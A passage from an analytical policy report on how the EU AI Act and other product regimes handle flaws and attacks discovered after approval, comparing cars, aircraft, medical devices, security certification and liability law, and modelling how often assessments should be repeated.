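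A provider that wants to repair its system quickly also has to preserve evidence. After a serious incident, it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider can avoid most of the delay by sending an incomplete first report, which Article 73 allows, and saving a copy of the old version before it patches the system.

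If the vendor built the tool on its own general-purpose model, it instead reports incidents to the AI Office, which alone supervises such systems. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to learn whether it will. The AI Office can fine a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company that takes in €1 million a day, that is up to €50,000 a day.

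### If the vendor learns nothing or has closed down

A provider has to investigate a risk or report an incident only once it becomes aware of it, which could give a vendor a reason not to look. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by requiring providers to monitor their systems, and Article 20 applies even if a provider only has reason to consider its tool non-compliant. A vendor that ignored complaints from retailers would therefore already be breaking the law. But if no customer complained and its monitoring plan looked sensible, the vendor could remain unaware of a risk without breaking any clear rule.

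If the vendor has gone out of business, the retailer takes over some of its duties. A deployer that identifies a serious incident and cannot reach the provider must follow the reporting rules in Article 73 itself. The authorities can also issue orders to deployers, importers or distributors. But the retailer probably has neither the source code nor the staff to repair the tool, so in practice it can only add human checks or stop using the tool.

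Nobody takes over monitoring the tool across all its customers. If ten companies use it, each watches only its own copy, and nine may keep using it after the tenth has discovered the trick. The Act does not require the companies to inform one another, so they would depend on an authority to connect the cases. An authority that finds a problem extending beyond its own country must inform the Commission and the other member states.

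### Connections and outside technology

Deployers often know about connections that the provider cannot see. Suppose the retailer links the recruitment tool to an AI assistant that automatically invites everyone on the shortlist and rejects everyone else. A manager might previously have noticed some of the manipulated CVs, but now the same trick affects every decision, even though the tool and the trick are unchanged.

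Article 72 requires providers to analyse a system's interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". Recital 155 adds other devices and software, but a recital explains the law and imposes no duty of its own. The Act requires the retailer to pass relevant monitoring results to the vendor, but does not expressly require it to report the new connection. A vendor can fill part of this gap by requiring customers, in its instructions, to report new connections. It cannot do so fully for police forces, because the monitoring rules exempt their sensitive operational data.

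Advances in outside technology are harder to monitor. AISI's simulated company network, for example, would have looked secure in its performance data until the week the newer models arrived. These advances could count as reasonably foreseeable risks under Article 9, especially now that so many have occurred. But the Act does not specify how far ahead a provider must look, or whether it must retest its system when a much more capable model appears.

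### Systems sold before the rules apply

Many systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start are exempt from all of these duties. Under Article 111, the Act covers their operators only if the design later changes significantly. The bans on prohibited practices still apply, and providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption has no end date for other systems, such as a private retailer's recruitment tool. Read literally, it covers monitoring, incident reports and orders under Article 82 as well as the assessment.

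The July 2026 amendments extended the exemption. The final text of Article 111 ties the cut-off to the dates on which the high-risk rules start to apply, which makes it 16 months later for Annex III uses and two years later for AI in Annex I products. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.

The amendments also clarified that the exemption covers a type and model, not just individual copies. If a provider lawfully sells one copy before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards without an assessment. A vendor that sold its first copy on 1 December 2027 could still be selling the same tool in 2035, while a competitor that started two days later would have to meet every requirement.

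This supports the objection that delay also weakens protection after the rules start. Every system released during the additional months can stay outside the rules for as long as its design does not change significantly. The lack of standards and national authorities justifies giving providers more time, but it does not justify permanently exempting systems sold in the meantime. The legislators could have kept the old cut-off and given providers until December 2027 to make newer systems comply.

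The exemption also discourages repairs. *Recital 177* treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so a routine patch should not end the exemption. But a vendor that needed to rebuild its ranking model to defeat the trick might lose the exemption and have to carry out a full assessment. It could avoid the assessment by leaving the weakness in place. The effect may be limited for products that change quickly, since providers tend to replace AI models within a year or two. It will be greatest for systems that stay in use for a long time with little maintenance, which are also the ones that accumulate known weaknesses.

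### General-purpose models

General-purpose models need no conformity assessment, so they have no certificate that could become outdated. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, instead have continuing duties to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They define these points themselves, for example by the time elapsed, the computing used or the number of people with access.

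Signatories must also update their risk report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. The Code's examples include new tools, new integrations, serious incidents involving similar models, and developments that make earlier evaluations unreliable. These triggers track R(t) more closely than anything in the high-risk rules, because new knowledge or a new environment can require an update even if the model stays the same.

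The word "materially" is the weak point, because the provider initially decides what is material. Suppose a newly published attack raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 1% to 3%. One provider may consider this threefold increase material, while another may consider it immaterial because the model still refuses 97%. It makes some sense to leave the decision to the provider, because it has the test results and usage data, and any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. But the provider also has a reason to find changes immaterial, since an update may oblige it to add expensive safeguards or delay a product. The AI Office can disagree with the provider's decision only if it learns of the change.

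The Code also requires a new report at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models. A signatory can skip this report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, even if attackers have learned a great deal about the model. The European Union describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect. Since July 2026, the Commission's role has been to assess whether this Code is adequate and publish the result, but it can no longer give the Code general validity through a binding act.

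Incident reports for these models can come earlier than for high-risk systems. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within five days. That report can warn the authorities before anyone has misused the stolen model. The deadlines for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and most other harms are the same as for high-risk systems. After the first report, providers send further reports every four weeks.

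### Static classes and heavy duties

Critics of the Act's risk classes have a stronger case than critics of its one-time assessment. Paz was concerned that a system in a low-risk class can become dangerous with no technical change. The duties to manage risk, monitor performance and report incidents do not apply to such a system. While preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

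The authorities' powers do not fill this gap either. They can evaluate any AI system that presents a risk, but an order under Article 79 depends on non-compliance, and a system not classed as high-risk has few requirements to breach. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can amend it, but adding a use affects every product with that use, so this is poorly suited to a single product that has become dangerous. Other laws, such as those on product safety or data protection, may still apply to that product.

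Other critics say the Act is already too burdensome. The legislators partly agreed in July 2026, when they found the burden of compliance "heavier than expected", but they attributed this to late standards and missing authorities. No provider has yet carried out post-market monitoring under the full high-risk rules, so there are no figures for its cost. Article 72 also requires monitoring only in proportion to the technology and its risks. A small vendor with one customer could probably comply with a monthly check and a search for published attacks, while a company whose tool ranks millions of applicants would need to do much more.

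Those who find the continuing duties sufficient can point out that Articles 9, 20, 72 and 82 together already allow a response to almost any new attack on a high-risk system. Whether it comes in time depends on how providers and authorities interpret words such as "appropriate" and "where relevant". A more explicit ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, prohibits providers from marketing AI systems that foreseeably generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent such images and correct any misuse that people observe or report. According to the accompanying recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, and the provider must respond when users get around them. The high-risk rules contain no equally direct duty to update safeguards as people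 find new ways to defeat them.

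## How do other regulated products deal with flaws found after approval?

Leverett, Clayton and Anderson argued in *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'* (2017) that safety regulators would have to move from testing products once to maintaining them for as long as people use them. Several fields now work this way, at least in part. Manufacturers of cars, aircraft, medical devices and security products can usually fix flaws without repeating the full approval process. The rules for cars and certified security products also provide for checking whether an unchanged product still resists new attacks.

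### The case for maintaining products

Research for the European Commission examined what happens to safety rules once most products contain networked software. In 2017 regulation was largely static. Laboratories tested products against standards that changed slowly, recalls were rare, and evidence from use took years to reach regulators. Networked software undermines this arrangement because attackers keep looking for new flaws and can attack devices remotely. Manufacturers then have to patch a car or a pump as often as a phone, and a regulator that tested only the first version knows little about the one in use.

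Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. Software defects probably caused at least six of 23 recalls that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put in its most serious class in the first half of 2010. In 2015 the FDA told hospitals to stop using one model of infusion pump, a year after a researcher showed that an outsider could change the dose remotely. Researchers had found similar problems in at least 300 other devices, but the FDA was unwilling to investigate how many more were vulnerable. Confusing controls on infusion pumps had also killed patients, but apparently no pump had ever been recalled for that reason. Leverett and colleagues chose these cases to support an argument, and the cases cannot show how much harm faster repairs would have prevented. They do suggest that the FDA responded more to publicity than to the number of deaths.

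Patches also change which flaws are worth fixing. Suppose a flaw in a million cars would cause €20 million in damage. A recall at €100 per car would cost €100 million, so a regulator might reasonably leave the flaw alone. If the manufacturer can repair every car over the air for €5 million in total, the flaw is worth fixing. Leverett and colleagues concluded that regulators should demand repairs for much smaller hazards once patches become cheap.

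A car sold in 2020 may still be on the road in 2045, and someone will have to write patches for its software. Manufacturers test that software on rigs that cost $50,000 or more, which they would rather rebuild for new models than keep for old ones. Leverett and colleagues suspected that regulators would have to compel manufacturers to keep the ability to patch. But badly designed duties can do harm. The US electricity regulator once imposed security controls on power plants that could start without help from the grid, and did not let operators pass on the cost. Some plant managers removed the diesel generators that gave their plants this ability, which made the grid less secure.

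### Cars

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on an American highway. Three days after the story appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers had been sharing their findings with the company for about nine months, and it had already released a patch that owners or dealers had to install by hand. The mobile network also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected the whole fleet at once without changing the cars. In the formula, this changed E(t) but not S.

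Under US law, a vehicle manufacturer must notify the regulator within five working days of identifying a safety defect, even if nobody has been hurt. It must then inform owners and repair the defect free of charge. But someone first has to decide that a vulnerability is a defect, and in the Jeep case that happened only after the vulnerability was publicized.

Two UN regulations deal with this more directly, and in the EU they have applied to all new cars since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to watch for new attacks and assess whether the protections in their existing vehicles still work. At least once a year, they must report the results to the approval authority and confirm that the protections remain effective. If the protections are no longer effective, the authority can require the manufacturer to fix the problem. It can also withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's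 security management, which lasts at most three years. This duty follows K(t) much more closely than the AI Act's post-market monitoring, which concerns a system's own performance. But it is slow, because manufacturers have a "reasonable" time to deal with new threats, and an annual report may come long after attackers have changed their methods.

Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to determine, before releasing an update, whether it affects any characteristic that the authority approved, such as braking. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or issue a new one. The manufacturer can release other updates immediately.

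### Aircraft

When aviation authorities find an unsafe condition in an aircraft that probably exists in others of the same design, they issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to correct it. The design stays approved, but nobody may fly an affected aircraft that does not comply by the directive's deadline, which can be before the next flight.

In 2015 Boeing found in laboratory tests that its 787 could lose all alternating-current power if the generators' control units had run for 248 days without a restart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at least every 120 days while Boeing developed new software. The restarts did not fix the flaw, but they prevented it from cutting the power as long as airlines kept doing them.

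Such stopgaps work less well when they depend on people under pressure. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond if the aircraft's software wrongly pushed the nose down. In December the FAA estimated that without a proper repair, about 15 more of the aircraft could crash over the fleet's life. The instructions did not prevent a second crash, which killed 157 people in March 2019. Authorities then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA let it fly again only in November 2020, with new software.

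### Medical devices

In 2016 an investment firm bet against the shares of St Jude Medical and then announced that it knew of vulnerabilities in the company's pacemakers. A year later the FDA approved a patch, and the manufacturer, by then part of Abbott, recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the US. Patients went to a clinic, where staff installed the patch in about three minutes without removing the device.

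Judging by earlier updates, Abbott told doctors that the patch would make about 0.003% of devices stop working completely, or about 14 of the 465,000. No attacker was known to have harmed a patient. If an attack and a failed update are equally bad, the patch is worthwhile only for a patient whose chance of a harmful attack over the remaining life of the pacemaker is above 3 in 100,000. The real threshold is lower, because the update is done in a clinic, where medical staff are present if the pacemaker fails. Still, a regulator may want to examine even a security patch before anyone installs it, because the patch itself can harm patients.

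The FDA does not examine most security patches for medical devices. Its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) classes routine patches as improvements that manufacturers can make without notifying the agency in advance. Manufacturers can also avoid formally reporting a more dangerous vulnerability if it has caused no serious harm and they tell customers within 30 days, fix the flaw within 60, and share information through a recognised industry group.

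Since March 2023, US law has also required manufacturers of new connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and patching vulnerabilities after sale. Joshua Corman, a security specialist quoted in CodeSecure's *FDA Laws and Submission Guidance Catches up with Cyber Risks*, compared the law to "minimum seatbelt laws for medical devices". Because the law applies to new devices, it does little for those already in hospitals.

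For AI devices, the FDA can approve planned changes in advance, much as the AI Act allows. The manufacturer describes what it will change, how it will test the result and what performance it will maintain, and can then release updates within those limits without another review. The guidance became final in December 2024. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that manufacturers wanted this option because re-approval was so slow and expensive that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. Some of the other 98% may not have needed an update, since many had been on sale for only a few years. Audits were slow in Europe too, where only seven of 35 notified bodies in a July 2023 count could offer one within a year. A change plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, which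 limits its use against attacks. It also excludes changes that introduce new risks or alter the device's intended use.

### Certified security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Governments license the laboratories that do the testing, because vendors would otherwise pick the most lenient one. A certificate covers one version of a product, usually in one configuration. According to Leverett and colleagues, this makes the tests poor at finding errors that arise between two products, where each vendor can blame the other.

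Certified products can also contain serious flaws. In 2017 researchers discovered that software in widely used chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been producing weak encryption keys since at least 2012. Laboratories had certified chips that contained this software. Estonia suspended the digital functions of about 760,000 identity cards until their holders updated them. Computer manufacturers that used the chips also had to issue patches.

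The EU's successor scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. Its certificates normally last five years at most, and holders have to monitor their products for vulnerabilities. If the threats to a certified product have changed but the product has not, the certification body can order a re-assessment, either at the holder's request or when it sees good reason. The laboratory reuses earlier results that still apply and concentrates on whether the product can withstand current attacks. The AI Act does not require an assessment to be repeated when only the threats have changed, and it gives notified bodies no equivalent procedure.

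### Connected products

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to almost all products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. From December 2027, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are expected to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. They must state the end date of support at the time of sale and keep each security patch available for at least ten years. They must also test their products' security regularly, which the AI Act does not explicitly require.

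Each copy must have all available security patches when the manufacturer places it on the market, whereas the AI Act's transitional rules let a provider keep selling identical copies of an old system.

Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning through a central EU platform and 72 hours to give details. It must inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. The duties extend to products already on the market, but manufacturers do not have to report attacks they knew about before the duties began, according to the European Commission.

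These deadlines are far shorter than the AI Act's usual 15 days, and they apply once there has been an attack, even without proof of serious harm. A manufacturer must repair a vulnerability that has only been published, but does not have to report it, and the platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. ComplexDiscovery points out that, as written, the Cyber Resilience Act allows fines only from December 2027, so for 15 months manufacturers must report but face no EU-level penalties if they don't. ENISA, the EU agency that runs the platform, has until September 2028 to publish its first analysis of the reports.

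| Product | What triggers action | Who must act | How fast | Does the approval survive the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | A safety defect (US); protections that no longer work (UN rules) | Manufacturer | 5 working days to notify the US regulator; a "reasonable" time under UN rules | Yes, but the authority must extend or renew it if an approved characteristic changes |
| Aircraft | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the same design | Authority issues a directive; operators carry it out | As the directive sets, sometimes before the next flight | Yes, but an aircraft cannot fly until it complies |
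| Medical devices (US) | A vulnerability that could harm patients | Manufacturer | 30 days to tell customers and 60 to fix it, to avoid a formal report | Yes, for routine patches and changes within an approved plan |
| Certified security products (EUCC) | A vulnerability or a changed threat | Certificate holder, then laboratory and certification body | 5 working days to submit a patch made under an approved procedure | Yes, subject to a later check for serious flaws |
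| Connected products | Any vulnerability for repair; an attack for reporting | Manufacturer | Repair without delay; reports after 24 and 72 hours | Yes, if the patch lowers the risk and leaves the purpose unchanged |

### When a patch threatens the certificate

All five regimes base approval on tests of one version of a product. If the manufacturer patches a flaw found later, customers use a version that nobody has approved, and if it doesn't, they use an approved version with a known flaw. Anderson (2018) warned on a lecture slide that software upgrades "can break certification".

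Whether it is better to wait for a new approval depends on the harm at stake on each side. Let h be the expected harm for each day the flaw stays open, and w the number of days that re-approval takes. Let f be the chance that the patch itself contains a dangerous fault, and H the harm that such a fault would cause. If re-approval would catch the fault, waiting is worthwhile only if

f × H > h × w.

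Suppose re-approval takes 180 days and leaving the flaw unpatched costs €1,000 a day, or €180,000 in total. If 1 patch in 100 is faulty and a faulty patch would cost €5 million, the expected loss from patching at once is €50,000, so the manufacturer should not wait for re-approval. If a faulty patch could bring down aircraft and cost €1 billion, the expected loss is €10 million, and the manufacturer should wait. It then makes sense to limit the product's use until the patch is approved, as the FAA did with the 787.

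The rules are generally stricter where a bad patch could do more harm. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly covers products where that harm would be small. It does not treat a security patch as a substantial modification if the patch is meant to lower the risk and leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged, even if it changes some of the product's functions. The FDA treats routine patches similarly. In aviation, where a bad patch can kill hundreds of people, the authority approves the repair before anyone installs it.

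Under EUCC, a manufacturer can have its procedure for making and distributing patches assessed along with the product. If a vulnerability with critical effects then appears, the manufacturer may distribute the patch while the laboratory is still evaluating it. This cuts w to almost nothing for customers and still gives them an independent check, though a faulty patch may do damage before the check is finished.

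These exemptions rely on the manufacturer to classify its own changes honestly. A company might label a new feature a security patch to avoid a fresh assessment. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, a new feature is still judged on its own merits, even if it ships with a patch. The AI Act has no comparable exemption for security patches.

### Products that affect each other

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), addresses combinations of products more explicitly than most product laws. It covers consumer products that have no safety law of their own and, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, fills gaps in the laws that cover other products. An assessment must consider a product's effect on other products that people will foreseeably use with it, including through a connection. It must also consider how other products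 might affect the one being assessed, as the extract in Techniques de l'Ingenieur's *European regulation 2023/988 and product safety assessment standards* shows.

An electric heater is safe while its owner is in the room, and a smart plug is a harmless switch. Together they let someone turn on a heater in an empty house after a curtain has blown against it. Both manufacturers have to account for this risk, because people obviously do plug heaters into smart plugs. Article 6, as reproduced in Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment*, says the assessment also covers protection against malicious outsiders and any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where the nature of the product requires it.

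*The sustainability of safety, security and privacy* (Anderson, 2019) describes how authorities used the EU's law on radio equipment to recall a children's watch, Enox's Safe-Kid One, because strangers could track and call the child wearing it. The weakness was in how the watch communicated with the company's server, so testing the watch by itself could have missed it.

The rule covers only what is foreseeable, so a manufacturer has to consider smart plugs but not a product that nobody has invented yet. The regulation also helps little with professional equipment, such as the four AI systems in CERRE's hospital. FDA guidance goes further in principle for such equipment by treating hospital networks, other devices and update servers as parts of one larger system, any of which can compromise a device. But a manufacturer cannot test every hospital's network, so the guidance describes the problem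 but does not fully solve it.

### Liability for flaws found later

People harmed by a defective product may be able to claim compensation even if no regulator acts. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even if customers only access it online, and AI providers count as manufacturers.

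A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts traditionally judged this as of the day the product went on sale. Under the new directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that day, courts judge its safety as of the day that control ends. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does.

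Suppose a company starts selling an app in March 2027 that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. In 2029 someone publishes an exploit, and the company, which could patch the app, does nothing. In 2030 an attacker uses the exploit and a patient is seriously injured. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not let the company avoid liability by showing that the app was safe in 2027, because it removes that defence where the defect is a missing update needed for safety. According to its recitals, the attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the company's liability either. If the company had issued a patch and the patient had carelessly failed to install it, a court could reduce or refuse compensation.

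The company's remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the flaw, judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than by what the company itself knew. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control, so the company might argue that it only has to show nobody could have discovered the flaw in 2027. The recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, which favours the patient and fits better with the rest of the directive. No court has had to decide the point yet.

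Better tools for finding flaws will make this defence harder to use. Leverett and colleagues argued that once someone has published a tool that finds a certain type of vulnerability, a manufacturer can hardly call such vulnerabilities unforeseeable. But the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are probably not "accessible" knowledge, so for now a manufacturer whose product relied on the affected cryptography could have a good defence.

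Under the directive, a product can become defective without being changed if new attacks leave it less safe than people are entitled to expect and its manufacturer could have patched it. The release of a better product or an improved version does not by itself make the older one defective.

The directive does not itself require manufacturers to supply updates. That duty comes from laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act. Prighter's *Recital 31* reproduces the Act's recital on how it relates to the directive. Support can end after five years, but victims can generally claim for ten years after a product went on the market, and for 25 if an injury is slow to appear. On a literal reading, a manufacturer that stops issuing patches after five years but could still issue them remains exposed to liability for another five. It could shorten that period by giving up the ability to update the product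 at all, which would be bad for everyone still using it.

Many harms from AI fall outside the directive. It covers death and injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. An applicant who loses an interview because others have fooled a recruitment tool has no claim under it, nor does a customer whose money a thief steals using a cloned voice. Both would have to rely on other laws.

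National differences remain too. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only three of the 27 member states had finished writing the directive into national law. Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a flaw was undiscoverable, while Germany will keep it for most products, so the provider of an AI product could be liable for such a flaw in Finland but not in Germany.

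### What carries over to AI

Several of these rules would work for AI systems with little change. A provider could report every year on whether its safeguards still withstand current attacks, as car manufacturers do. It could also release an urgent patch while an assessor was still checking the patch, as under EUCC. Some AI products will fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. Its recitals require manufacturers of high-risk AI to consider attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. The Act covers software sold as a product and the remote services it needs, so a chatbot available only through a website is probably outside it.

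The first difficulty is that patches for AI models are usually partial, whereas the Jeep patch closed the route the researchers had used and left the owner with nothing more to do. Suppose a patch to a language model cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%. An attacker who needed two attempts on average now needs 20, which may take a few extra minutes. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's final report would be due 14 days after the patch, even though the attack still sometimes works. Aviation rules handle partial fixes better. A directive can require airlines to repeat an inspection or a restart until a permanent repair, which the FAA calls a terminating action, is available. Many weaknesses in language models may never have a permanent repair, so the checks would have to continue for as long as the model is in use.

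AI models also lack a specification of correct behaviour. A pump that delivers 10 millilitres when the nurse has set it to 5 is faulty, and everyone can agree on that before anyone is hurt. If a chatbot gives a parent medical advice that doctors disagree about, it is unclear whether there is a flaw to report. This makes it hard to apply rules that are triggered by a "defect" or an "unsafe condition".

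González and colleagues propose that manufacturers settle part of this before approval by choosing the measures of performance, setting the size of change that counts as significant, and deciding what to do if an update helps some patients and harms others. This is feasible for a system that looks for blood clots in scans, but much harder for a general-purpose system, which, as CERRE observes, has no assessed purpose to measure against. The liability test works better for general-purpose systems because a court doesn't need a technical specification to ask what safety people were entitled to expect, but it applies only after someone has been injured.

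The third difference is scale, because one general-purpose model can be part of thousands of products, as Infineon's software was. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a shared component must tell the company that maintains it and share any fix it has developed. If attackers exploit the flaw, every manufacturer whose product is affected must report it separately, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. For a model inside 5,000 products, that could mean 5,000 early warnings about one flaw, all entered by hand because the reporting platform has no automated way to file.

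Fixing a flaw in a language model is harder than completing the paperwork for the fix. A chip manufacturer can usually describe exactly what its patch changes, but when a supplier retrains a language model to resist an attack, the model's answers may shift in every product built on it. Each provider has tested only its own product with the old version. If the new version causes a serious problem in 1% of 5,000 products, 50 are affected. In a car recall, the first few thousand repairs would reveal such a problem before most owners had visited a garage, but a supplier that hosts its model can replace it everywhere in an afternoon. To get the same protection, the supplier would have to release the new version in stages and leave the old one, with its known flaw, available to providers that had not finished their tests.

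## What could supplement a one-time assessment, and at what cost?

Regulators and providers could supplement a one-time assessment by checking the system again on a fixed date, after an event outside the system, or when an assumption behind the first result no longer holds. They could also monitor the system continuously, share reports of flaws, or withdraw the system until it is repaired. Most of these proposals have little or no track record with AI, so the case for them rests largely on reasoning and on experience with other products.

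| Supplement | What sets it off | Who would normally pay | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that expires | A date | Provider | Risk can rise the day after a check |
| Reassessment after outside events | A published exploit or a new attack tool | Provider | Events that nobody notices |
| Assurance with stated assumptions | An assumption stops holding | Audited company | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
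| Updated safety case | New evidence against part of the argument | Provider | The provider can rewrite the argument without new tests |
| Revocable machine-readable authorisation | An incident, false evidence, a change of scope or a new threshold | Operator, partly through insurance | A mistaken revocation can shut down a working service |
| Continuous estimation | Unusual behaviour | Provider or deployer | Threats that have not yet reached the system |
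| Shared reports of flaws | A discovery | Finders, providers and a public body | Leaks before the repair |
| Withdrawal or rollback | A risk too high to leave until the repair | Provider and users, who lose the service | Models that people have already downloaded |

### How often to repeat an assessment

An approval that expires, like a notified body's certificate under the AI Act, requires a reassessment even if nobody has noticed a problem. The interval should balance the expense of frequent assessments against the longer time that new risks go undiscovered when assessments are rare.

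Suppose an assessment costs c and the provider repeats it every τ years, which comes to c/τ a year. Events that raise the risk, such as the publication of an exploit, arrive at random λ times a year. Each causes harm worth h a year until an assessment reveals it and the provider repairs the system. On average, an event happens halfway between two assessments and does harm for τ/2 years. The total yearly cost is

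c/τ + λhτ/2.

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to τ, −c/τ² + λh/2, is zero, which gives

τ = √(2c/(λh)).

In an invented example, an assessment costs €40,000, two events a year raise the risk, and each event does €100,000 of harm a year until someone notices it. The best interval between assessments is then √0.4 years, or about 7.6 months.

| Interval | Assessments per year | Harm per year | Total per year |
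|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €480,000 | €8,000 | €488,000 |
| 7.6 months | €63,000 | €63,000 | €126,000 |
| 1 year | €40,000 | €100,000 | €140,000 |
| 4 years | €10,000 | €400,000 | €410,000 |

If events came four times as often, the best interval would halve to 3.8 months and the yearly cost would double. Nobody knows λ or h precisely for an AI system, but rough estimates are good enough. Someone who gets λ wrong by a factor of four will choose an interval that is wrong by a factor of two, which raises the yearly cost by only 25%. A four-year interval would be best in this example only if events occurred about once every 20 years.

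The formula assumes that every assessment finds every new weakness. If an assessment finds each one only half the time, a weakness stays undetected for one extra interval on average. The best interval then shrinks to 4.4 months, and the yearly cost rises to about €219,000.

The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. The provider pays for the assessments, but customers and strangers may suffer most of the harm. A provider that bears only a tenth of the harm would save money by waiting two years between assessments, but the total cost to everyone would be €220,000 a year. This is a reason for the law, rather than the provider, to set the interval.

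### When an outside event should trigger a check

A provider that watches for new exploits and attack tools can check its system when one appears, instead of waiting for a scheduled date. Suppose, in the same example, that the watching costs €20,000 a year and that the provider completes each check and repair within two weeks of the event. The two events cause about €7,700 of harm. If each event leads to a full assessment, the yearly total is about €108,000, slightly less than with the best fixed schedule. If a narrower €10,000 check after each event is enough, the total falls to about €48,000.

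False alarms cost as much to check as real ones. If every alarm led to a full assessment, one false alarm every two years would cancel the advantage of event triggers over a fixed schedule. If each check cost €10,000, the provider could afford seven a year. Event triggers are therefore better than a fixed schedule if people outside the company can see most of the events and the provider can check each one cheaply.

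They do nothing about events that stay secret, such as the private exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied. Full assessments on a fixed schedule can serve as a fallback for these, but only if the assessors find the weakness themselves. If monitoring catches three quarters of the events, the scheduled assessments have to deal with only the remaining quarter, and the best interval between them doubles to about 15 months.

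Lawmakers have so far defined few triggers of this kind. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the laws that California and New York passed in 2025 require developers of advanced models to summarise their internal use every quarter and review their safety framework every year. Neither law defines which system changes require an update between those deadlines. A trigger works best if an outsider can verify that it has occurred. Anyone can check whether a working exploit is public, but a provider and a regulator can spend months disputing whether risk has risen "materially".

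### Assurance that depends on stated assumptions

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a "live certification" for developers of the most capable models. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and would define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete.

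The frequency of checks would depend on how quickly each part of the company or system changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. Releases, training runs and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews, and software would continuously track behaviour and settings that can change daily. This would cost less than repeating every check as often as the fastest-changing part requires.

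The example conditions all concern the system and how the company offers it. To deal with time-variant risk, a certificate would also need conditions about the outside world. For a bank's voice check, one condition could be that no widely available cloning tool gets past it more than once in 1,000 attempts. Under that condition, a certificate for Amazon's commercial system would have lapsed in 2023, when Kassis and Hengartner measured an attack success rate of 10%. An auditor can write such a condition only for a threat that someone has thought of, and someone has to keep testing whether the condition holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on what should trigger a new certification, such as how large a gain in a model's abilities would require one.

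A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for hazardous plants. A safety case can also show what happens to a safety claim when one of its conditions fails. Suppose a bank claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 impostors get into an account, based on evidence that 1 in 1,000 can pass the voice check and 2% know the PIN. If the two are independent, 1 in 50,000 impostors pass both. If voice cloning later lets 1 in 10 pass the voice check, the figure rises to 1 in 500 and the claim fails. The bank can see which evidence is out of date. It can also see that adding another independent check that stops more than 95% of impostors would restore the claim.

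Updating one branch of a safety case's argument costs much less than a new assessment, which makes event triggers more affordable. But the provider writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. The provider may respond to a new attack by arguing that the attack does not matter, so an update needs new test results as well as new text.

### Machine-readable authorisation

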